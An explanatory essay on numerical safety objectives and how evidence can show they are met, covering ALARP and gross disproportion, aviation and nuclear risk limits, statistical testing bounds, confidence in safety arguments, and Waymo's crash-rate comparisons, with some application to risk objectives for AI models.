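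ONR wrote these figures for its inspectors, and they have no legal force. An old plant that exceeds a basic safety level may keep running for a time if its operator shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Below the regulatory focus level, inspectors should stop seeking improvements and spend their time elsewhere, but that level is not a target either. ONR also warns inspectors not to accept a few weeks of high risk merely because the average over the year is acceptable.

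### How much must an operator spend under ALARP?

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when an unsupported section of underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board pointed to the expense of shoring up its roadways. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", and that a mine owner must weigh the risk, before any accident happens, against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

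The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 uses similar wording, and ONR still explains ALARP as a comparison of risk with money, time or trouble. But HSE expects operators to meet established good practice as a minimum before they make that comparison, whatever the estimated risk. If good practice is to put a guard on a machine, the machine needs a guard even if someone uses it for only five minutes. Calculation mainly helps operators decide whether to do more than good practice requires.

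Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten people living nearby. A new shut-off valve would prevent nine in ten of these explosions, and the plant will run for another 25 years. The expected number of deaths averted is

10⁻⁴ × 10 × 0.9 × 25 = 0.0225.

The next step is to multiply by the value of preventing a fatality. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, a figure it derived from the transport department's appraisals of new roads. The department's value had risen to roughly £2 million by the early 2020s. The value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the valve's safety benefit is worth £45,000.

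Finally, the operator multiplies by a disproportion factor, because the law requires spending beyond the point where cost equals benefit. UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, notes that HSE insists the disproportion must be gross but does not define "gross". For the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers and between 2 and 10 for the public, depending on the level of risk. For the plant's neighbours, a factor of 2 would require the operator to spend up to £90,000, and a factor of 10 up to £450,000. If the valve costs £100,000, the operator would have to buy it at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 2.

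The estimate of the explosion's frequency matters just as much. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the benefit is £450,000 before any factor is applied. Estimates for rare accidents are often badly wrong, which is one argument for the factor. Another is that the people who would die are usually not the people paying for the valve.

Critics reply that the test is bad law and wastes money. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, cites *Baker v Quantum*, in which the Supreme Court called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. A government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation in 2025 recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with one of what is proportionate to the level of risk. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the review criticised ALARP for sometimes working as a "ratchet" that pushes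 risks ever lower for negligible benefit. The objection is strongest for risks that are already tiny. In the example, even a factor of 10 would not require the operator to spend half a million pounds, so an operator who felt obliged to spend more would be misapplying the test.

### Aviation, American reactors and European railways

Aviation regulators limit the individual traveller's risk indirectly, by limiting the aircraft's failures. In American and European rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board. No single failure may cause it, and its average probability must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The limit for "hazardous" conditions, the next grade down, is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Kelly's limit on losing all wheel braking without warning, 5 × 10⁻⁷ over a five-hour flight, is the same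 hourly rate.

Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ from accident records and an assumed number of failure conditions. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. A design with 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, would have accidents from system failures alone as often as earlier airliners had them from all causes.

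The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals set limits on reactor risk by comparison with the other risks Americans face. For an average person within a mile of a plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Commission staff have commonly put these limits at about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer.

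A limit set as a percentage of background risk is easy to explain, but it can change even when the reactor does not. If better roads and hospitals halved the rate of accidental death, the first limit would halve too. The American goals concern average people in an area, whereas HSE also calculates the risk to a hypothetical person at greatest risk. A plant could meet a limit for the average neighbour but exceed it for people living at the site boundary.

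European railways can often avoid numbers altogether. Under a European Union regulation of 2013, a company that makes a significant change to a railway may justify the risk from each hazard in one of three ways:

- **Codes of practice.** The company follows a recognised standard that deals with the hazard.
- **A reference system.** It shows that the new system is at least as safe as a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still win approval today. The functions, interfaces and operating conditions must also be similar.
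- **Explicit risk estimation.** It estimates the frequency and severity of the harm and compares them with a stated criterion.

For technical systems, a 2015 amendment added criteria for the explicit estimates. A failure that could lead directly to an accident with many victims must occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷.

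A comparative objective requires a system to be at least as safe as a named alternative, called the reference system. With this kind of objective, a railway doesn't have to decide how many deaths are tolerable each time it replaces a signal. But the railway then accepts whatever risk people tolerated from the old signal, and a radically new technology may have no suitable reference.

### One system, three verdicts

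Judging the same system by individual risk, societal risk and risk per hour can lead to different conclusions. Suppose airlines operate 5,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year with 150 people on board. One catastrophic failure condition occurs at exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and kills everyone on the aircraft.

The aircraft just meets the aviation limit. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year has an annual risk of 8 × 10⁻⁷ of dying from this failure, and a passenger who flies 20 hours has a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Both risks are in HSE's broadly acceptable band. But the whole fleet flies 15 million hours a year, so it will have about one such crash every 67 years.

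Societal risk concerns this total harm, and in particular the chance that many people die at once. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE didn't write this limit for aircraft, and whether the system would meet it depends on whether we count one aircraft or the whole fleet of 5,000 as the system. A single aircraft would meet it easily, with one crash in about 330,000 years, but the fleet's crash frequency would be 75 times the limit.

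Conversely, the risk to an individual can be unacceptable even where no accident could kill 50 people. An example is a worker alone in a remote pumping station who has a 1 in 500 chance of dying there each year.

British regulators had to decide whether to limit the risk from each nuclear reactor or from all of them together. In 1988, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be barely tolerable from a whole programme of modern reactors. In its 1992 revision, HSE still held that a programme must have some maximum size, but it did not try to calculate that size because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and companies would propose stations one at a time. It decided to limit the risk from each plant instead. This limit was easier to apply, but the national risk rises with each new plant even if every plant meets it.

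The frequency of 1 in 5,000 comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical installations on the Thames. HSE studied the danger to people nearby, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In its nuclear document, HSE put that risk at about 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties. The later criterion applies the same frequency to 50 deaths, so it is considerably stricter for large accidents than the Canvey figure.

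ONR is even stricter than HSE. Its basic safety level for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year, a twentieth of the frequency HSE would tolerate for accidents that kill 50. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective for AI, a probability below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This is the same frequency as ONR's lower boundary, but for a larger disaster.

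### Can such limits be justified?

Most of these figures are realistic because they describe risks that people already run, but that doesn't show that anyone was right to impose those risks. Miners may have accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of death because there was no other work nearby. HSE can reply that the figure is a ceiling, that ALARP requires employers to do better, and that most of them do. This is a good reply as long as someone enforces ALARP.

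For the public, the comparison with everyday risks is weaker. HSE reckons that five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a 1 in 100 yearly risk of death, but climbers choose that risk and can stop. People who live below a dam bear a risk for the benefit of others who live far away. HSE accepts that people demand much lower risks when the risks are imposed on them, and concludes that only public discussion, representative institutions and the courts can settle whether to take such risks. These procedures make the decision more legitimate, but a majority that wants cheap electricity can still outvote the few thousand people who live beside a reactor. An upper limit on individual risk gives that minority protection that a comparison of total costs and benefits can't.

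HSE's limit on risk to the public applies to each large plant separately, so a family living near three plants could face three times the limit without any operator exceeding it.

The usual reply to the many people who object to putting a price on life is that any decision to stop spending on safety implies one, whether or not anyone states it. An operator who refuses to pay £10 million for the valve in the earlier example has declined to spend about £440 million per expected death averted. Stating the value at least lets others challenge it. But the calculation gives the same answer whether the risk falls on one person or on a whole town, and it treats all deaths alike. HSE notes that a cancer caused by radiation typically takes about 15 years of life and an accident about 35. It calculates that the cancer death could count as 0.43 of an accidental one, although its main comparisons count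 them equally.

Stricter limits for large accidents raise a different difficulty. They treat a hundred deaths in one explosion as worse than a hundred deaths in separate accidents, even though the loss of life is the same, and money spent on preventing the explosion might have saved more lives on the roads. The argument for stricter limits is that disasters can do other harm as well. A release on the scale of Chernobyl makes land and buildings unusable and harms people for decades. HSE would have liked to measure this "total detriment", but there was no agreed way to weigh its parts. The number of deaths serves as a proxy, but it is a poor one when most of the harm is of another kind.

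Public feeling sometimes leads governments to regulate an activity even when the yearly risk of death alone gives them no reason to. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies offering adventure activities. HSE recounts that the consultation paper described the historical risk of death as low and noted that regulators normally reserve licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. The public still supported licensing, apparently because people expect a very high standard of care from those who take charge of children.

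HSE wrote in its nuclear document that the final judgement was for Parliament and the public, but in practice regulators have supplied the figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define a national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026, ministers promised the UK Parliament that an independent panel of experts would review how the nuclear industry and its regulators interpret HSE's framework.

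## Can evidence show that a numerical objective has been met?

The most direct way for a developer to show that a system meets a numerical limit is to operate it and count its failures. This works well for loose limits. For example, an engineer can check that a machine fails less than once in 100 hours by running it for a few thousand hours. The method works badly for limits as strict as those in aviation and nuclear power, because many systems that miss these limits will, like those that meet them, almost never fail during a test.

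### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial. A trial might be one flight or one hour of operation, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician who wants a 95% upper limit on p looks for the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

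(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 flights without a failure, the upper limit is about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Demonstrating Kelly's limit of one unannounced loss of braking in two million flights would take six million flights without such a loss. For aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the test would have to last 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A single failure during the test would raise the required time to about 4.7 billion hours.

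*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% in this calculation means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that this system is within the limit. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results.

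Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took the Bayesian approach and reached much the same answer. In their analysis, an assessor who starts out knowing almost nothing about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The assessor would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving the program an even chance of surviving another billion. They did not think the aviation requirement was absurd, since at 10⁻⁹ per hour a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

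Repairing faults found during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that cause rare failures. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers achieved an extremely low failure rate, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time. They argued that better statistical methods would not help, because there is too little evidence to analyze.

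Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar argument in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. They allowed an exception for systems that receive only one input a day in service. If engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. This does not shorten testing for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

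Faster computers have since made it practical to run many more simulated tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has moved the limits of what testing can show. But as the number of simulated tests grows, the main doubts become whether the simulator behaves like the real system and whether the program that checks the results can detect failures. They also complain that other writers wrongly credit them with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, when what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence a decision requires.

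### A limit on an AI model's whole deployment

Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective limits disasters caused by an AI model to 10⁻⁷ a year. By the same formula, showing that a model meets this limit would take 30 million years of deployment without a disaster. A developer might hope to shorten this by running a million copies of the model at once, which would provide a million copy-years of operation each year.

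Running more copies doesn't shorten the test, because the limit applies to all the copies together. If the limit for a million copies is one disaster in ten million years, the limit for each copy is one in ten trillion years. Showing that a copy meets this limit requires 30 trillion copy-years of operation, which would take a million copies 30 million years. In aviation, by contrast, the limit applies to each flight hour of each aircraft, so the hours flown by a whole fleet count as evidence.

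Testing far more copies than the developer will deploy would help if the copies' failures were independent, but they may not be, because all the copies run in the same world in the same year. Suppose every copy would make the same disastrous mistake, but only in a kind of international crisis that happens once in a thousand years. A year-long test of a billion copies would have a 99.9% chance of producing no disaster, even though the deployment's risk would be one in a thousand a year, 10,000 times the limit. Copies could also do harm by acting together, and testing them separately would not reveal this.

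Even a modest departure from independence can matter. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), by Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao, compares assessors who assume independent tests with a sceptic who allows for some dependence. As tests continue without a failure, their confidence at first rises together. Later, the assessors who assume independence approach certainty, while the sceptic's confidence peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because a mediocre system would also produce a very long run of successes if its successes came in long streaks. The sceptic assumes the worst about such streaks, so the result is more a warning about weak prior evidence than a reason to stop testing.

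A test also has to resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into the rate for another. The difficulty is greater with a public AI model, because people who want to misuse it will search for requests the testers didn't try rather than send a random sample. Developers also change their models, and users find new ways to apply them, so a long record may describe a version or a pattern of use that no longer exists.

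### What engineers add to testing

Engineers rarely rely on testing a whole system. For Kelly's brakes, a few thousand hours of testing are enough to measure how often a single control unit fails, and the fault tree combines that rate with others, so nobody has to observe six million flights. This approach depends on the tree including every important cause of failure and on the two units failing independently.

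Engineers can make it plausible that failures from physical wear and breakage are independent by giving each unit its own power supply, wiring and housing. This is harder for design faults, because identical units contain the same ones. One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of a program and choose the output by majority vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each of three versions has a one in a million chance of failing in a given run, and they fail independently, two or more will fail in the same run about three times per trillion runs.

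John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Coincident failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody, so the failure of one version makes the failure of another more likely. Using separate versions still improved reliability in experiments, but by less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

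Ordinary testing is also unlikely to reveal a small amount of dependence between versions. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and some pair of them fails together once in ten million hours. If the versions failed independently, a pair would fail together only about three times in ten billion hours, so an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of coincident failures by a factor of more than 300. A hundred years of testing would have only about an 8% chance of exposing the error.

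Experience with earlier products is another source of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini apply a standard formula to a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. For an assessor with no other information, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes in eight projects give a 90% chance that the next one succeeds. They think even this is generous, because the new product is never quite like the old ones and companies seldom know whether their past products achieved extremely low failure rates. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of fault, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

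Conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. Ordinary Bayesian calculations need a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues object that assessors who have to supply one will add assumptions they can't justify, and that these assumptions can determine the answer when the data contain few or no failures. In their method, the assessor can state just a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal. The method then uses whichever prior gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this belief.

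Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and let p be the less demanding limit that the system has to meet. In the worst case, if the system meets the goal it only just does so, and if it misses the goal its failure rate is just above p, where a clean test record is as likely as it can be for an unacceptable system. Setting the number of failures to zero in Zhao and colleagues' theorem, the confidence that the system meets the limit after n clean trials is at least

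θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this to two limits. In both cases the goal is ten times stricter than the limit, and the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the system meets the goal.

| Limit | Testing without failure | Confidence that the system meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 10,000 demands | 95.7% |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 99.3% |
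| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 10,000 hours | 90.00008% |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1 million hours | 90.008% |

For the looser limit, combining prior evidence with testing works well. The zero-failure bound alone would require 30,000 demands for 95% confidence, though "confidence" has a different meaning there. For the stricter limit, more than a century of testing adds almost no confidence, so nearly all of it comes from whatever justified the original 90%.

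Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable, or most conservative, prior depends on the question. The most conservative prior for judging whether a failure rate is below a limit differs from the one for judging whether the software will handle its next thousand demands without failing. An assessor who uses the prior for one question to answer the other may be too optimistic. The calculation above also assumes independent trials.

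Regulators have dealt with these limits on evidence in different ways. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. A plant that needed a lower figure had to use separate protection systems to reach it. Aviation authorities kept the limit of 10⁻⁹ for aircraft systems, but they found no credible way to estimate the failure probability of software, so they judged it by how carefully its developers had worked. Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach provided far less assurance than required. Rushby defended it in 2015, noting that investigators had never traced a serious airliner incident to software that departed from its requirements, although some incidents had involved faulty requirements.

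Rushby also offers an explanation of how aviation can rely on so little testing. A new aircraft type might make a thousand test flights, while the whole fleet may eventually make a billion flights. At first, the regulator needs confidence only in the relatively few flights that a small fleet will make in its first six months. If these go well, they are evidence that a larger fleet will be safe for the next six months. The method still requires high initial confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. It also suits aviation because an early failure would destroy one aircraft and warn the operators of the rest. A staged release of an AI model gives similar protection only if early failures are small enough to survive and learn from.

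### When the argument itself may be wrong

A probability of 10⁻⁷ from a fault tree is the risk assuming the tree is correct. The reader of a safety case needs a probability of harm that also accounts for the chance that the tree is wrong.

Suppose a safety case for an AI model concludes that the probability of a disaster is 10⁻⁷ a year. Reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the true probability is 10⁻⁴ a year. The overall probability is

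0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ + 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.1 × 10⁻⁶.

This total is about 50 times the figure in the safety case, and the possible flaw accounts for 98% of it. Safeguards that cut the safety case's figure from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ would barely change the total if the doubts about the argument remained. To bring the flaw's contribution down to 10⁻⁷, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw from 5% to 0.1%, or find protection that works even if the argument is wrong.

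Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) made the general point in *Probing the Improbable*, where they applied it to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. They think one in a thousand is rather optimistic for the chance of a flaw. One statistical model they cite implies that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

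Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake could generally mean the risk is either higher or lower than the report's figure. But when an estimate is already close to zero, there is hardly any room below it, so almost any correction is upwards. They also say that a second, independent argument helps with very low limits, which seem unattainable because no argument is ever certain. If two arguments for the AI model each had a 5% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed with a probability of 0.25%, and the total risk would fall to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. This still exceeds 10⁻⁷, and it requires the two arguments to fail independently, which they would not do if they relied on the same capability tests.

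The figures of 5% and 10⁻⁴ are guesses that a developer could dispute, but even crude guesses are enough to show where the risk comes from. They also show that an objective stated only as a rate is incomplete. Whoever sets it must also decide whether the limit applies to the developer's calculated result or to the overall probability and, if it applies to the calculated result, how confident a reviewer must be in that result.

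### Arguing for confidence

Safety engineers had usually mixed evidence about a system with reasons to trust that evidence. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed separating them. The safety argument would deal only with hazards and how the design controls them, and an accompanying confidence argument would explain why a sceptic should believe the safety argument. They thought that combining the two had produced rambling documents in which reviewers easily overlooked weaknesses.

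The two arguments are connected at "assurance claim points", which authors mark on the links of a GSN diagram. In the control-system example, one link joins the claim that hazard H2 occurs less than once in a million years to the fault tree that supports it. The confidence argument for that link would explain why a fault tree is suitable evidence and why this one is trustworthy. For a link between a goal and its sub-goals, the confidence argument would address whether the sub-goals are sufficient, and for a link between a goal and its context, it might address whether the hazard list is right.

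For each link, whoever writes the safety case has to give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining gaps in their knowledge, and argue that these gaps are small enough to accept. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an "assurance deficit". If nobody has checked whether two brake control units share a power supply, that is a deficit, and checking could strengthen the safety case or overturn it. Reviewers can therefore use a list of deficits to decide where to look for contrary evidence, but they can't learn from it whether the chance of a flaw is 5% or 0.1%. Hawkins and colleagues left that step to "those who believe that quantification can reap further utility".

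Several researchers have tried to show that a numerical objective has been met. The simplest method is to give each piece of supporting evidence a probability and combine the probabilities. Rushby describes a result from probability logic: if a conclusion follows from ten claims that are each 99% certain, confidence in it is at least 90%. With a hundred such claims, that minimum falls to zero, and if the claims are independent, the confidence is 37%. He considers both calculations too crude and pessimistic to measure confidence in a real safety case, but thinks they show how much one weak claim can matter.

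Another proposal is to score a safety case by the fraction of reviewers' objections that have been answered. Rushby replies that anyone can improve this score by adding objections that are easy to answer. He prefers an argument whose upper steps are strictly logical, so that all the doubt lies in the evidence at the bottom, together with a vigorous search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. He and Robin Bloomfield later developed these ideas into Assurance 2.0. Anyone writing a safety case this way must justify each step of the argument explicitly, record the defeaters they have considered, and assess the risk from any doubts they can't resolve. Probabilities can help weigh the evidence, but only after the argument has passed a logical check.

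In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA made the strongest criticism of the numerical methods. They reviewed the published techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that proponents usually supported a technique with an example in which the answer looked plausible, and seldom with an experiment or a study of past systems. They then constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible answers, and concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Their criticism applies to methods meant to work out what reviewers should believe, so it does not affect the flawed-argument calculation, which shows only what follows if reviewers hold certain beliefs.

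The same difficulty has appeared with frontier AI. In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model lacked the ability to help people carry out cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so revealed ways to improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who give probabilities, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Such a panel can produce consistent estimates that are wrong, particularly if its members are copies of one model and share its blind spots.

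## What objectives are used for self-driving cars and other machine-learning systems?

Developers of self-driving cars usually aim to make the car at least as safe as a human driver, an objective engineers call "positive risk balance". They rarely commit to a fixed number of deaths per mile. The objective is comparative, like the rule that lets a European railway judge a new signal against an old one. It is also practical, because people crash often enough that a developer with a large fleet can check part of the claim by counting crashes.

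### What "as safe as a human driver" leaves open

The average crash rate for all drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers cover 10% of all miles but have 30% of the crashes. Everyone else then has a crash rate 22% below the average, and a car that is 10% safer than average has a crash rate about 16% higher than theirs. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions stricter alternatives, including comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers and aiming for no at-fault losses.

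A comparison with human drivers also depends on which cars they drive, since many new cars can brake automatically. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so the choice of comparison group made little difference in that case.

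The choice of roads makes a much larger difference. Waymo publishes injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and for human drivers, and adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| City | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Atlanta area | 6.44 | 0.81 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 |

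A car with three injury crashes per million miles would have 55% fewer such crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 54% more than those in Phoenix. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human crash risk is also higher at night, especially at weekends, so a taxi fleet that works late needs a different benchmark from one that carries commuters.

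An average can also hide added risk to some people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 20 of every 100 people killed before were pedestrians, the technology would reduce those 100 deaths to 50, but 40 of the 50 would be pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10, so the technology would pass a test that only required fewer total deaths.

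### Waymo's top-level claim and its acceptance criteria

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives the top-level goal of Waymo's safety case as "absence of unreasonable risk". The comparison with human drivers comes lower in the argument. The phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" comes from ISO 26262, an international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles. The standard defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", a criterion that engineers cannot test a car against.

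UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, doesn't set a required level of safety either. Koopman and Widen explain that it leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case. It highly recommends adding up the risks from different hazards, whereas ISO 26262 lets developers deal with each hazard separately and never total the risk. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment, and it requires developers to keep measuring safety after release.

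Waymo makes its safety goal testable by dividing hazards into three groups and setting acceptance criteria for each. The groups are hazards built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors; hazards in how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and hazards in running the service, such as a stranger getting into the car. The acceptance criteria are the conditions under which Waymo will treat the remaining risk as reasonable. The criteria for driving must cover conflicts that the car starts or responds to, minor and severe harm, and normal and degraded equipment. Some apply to single events and others to rates over many miles.

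*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases new software.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, against a benchmark derived from human driving |
| Collision avoidance | How the car handles conflicts that others start, against a reference such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road |
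| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, slows or gets stranded, against target rates |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and resolved each risk above "very low" on time |

The first two criteria compare the car with different human drivers, and the second is stricter because the model driver is never drunk or distracted. The last criterion is a process requirement.

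Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one figure because it considers a complete numerical total currently impossible. Specialists report on each criterion, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage or a slow introduction in one city. Failing one criterion doesn't automatically block a release, although single events have blocked one.

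The 2025 paper contains no numerical targets. It argues that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks once they have agreed on what to measure. Until then, outsiders can see what Waymo examines but not how good a result has to be. The same board approves both the targets and the release. This arrangement worried Buhl and colleagues because a developer could choose targets its system already meets. As internal safeguards, Waymo fixes the targets before each review and has the safety case written by people who didn't develop the methods being assessed.

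### What Waymo's mileage can and cannot settle

Crash records give outsiders firmer evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compares crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks based on police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*, the rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. *Automated vehicles* (2026), from Britain's Department for Transport, cites an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes of all types.

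Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

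The benchmark for injury crashes depends on an estimate that people fail to report 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The choice of outcome matters more than the adjustment. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

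In 2026, researchers outside Waymo, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached similar conclusions. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) reports their main result, 81% fewer injury crashes. Crashes overall were 76% rarer in Phoenix but only 35% rarer in San Francisco, perhaps because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The mileage data still came from Waymo. IIHS notes that no national rule requires companies to report mileage and that Waymo's competitors publish little or none, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

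In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure bound to American roads, which then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

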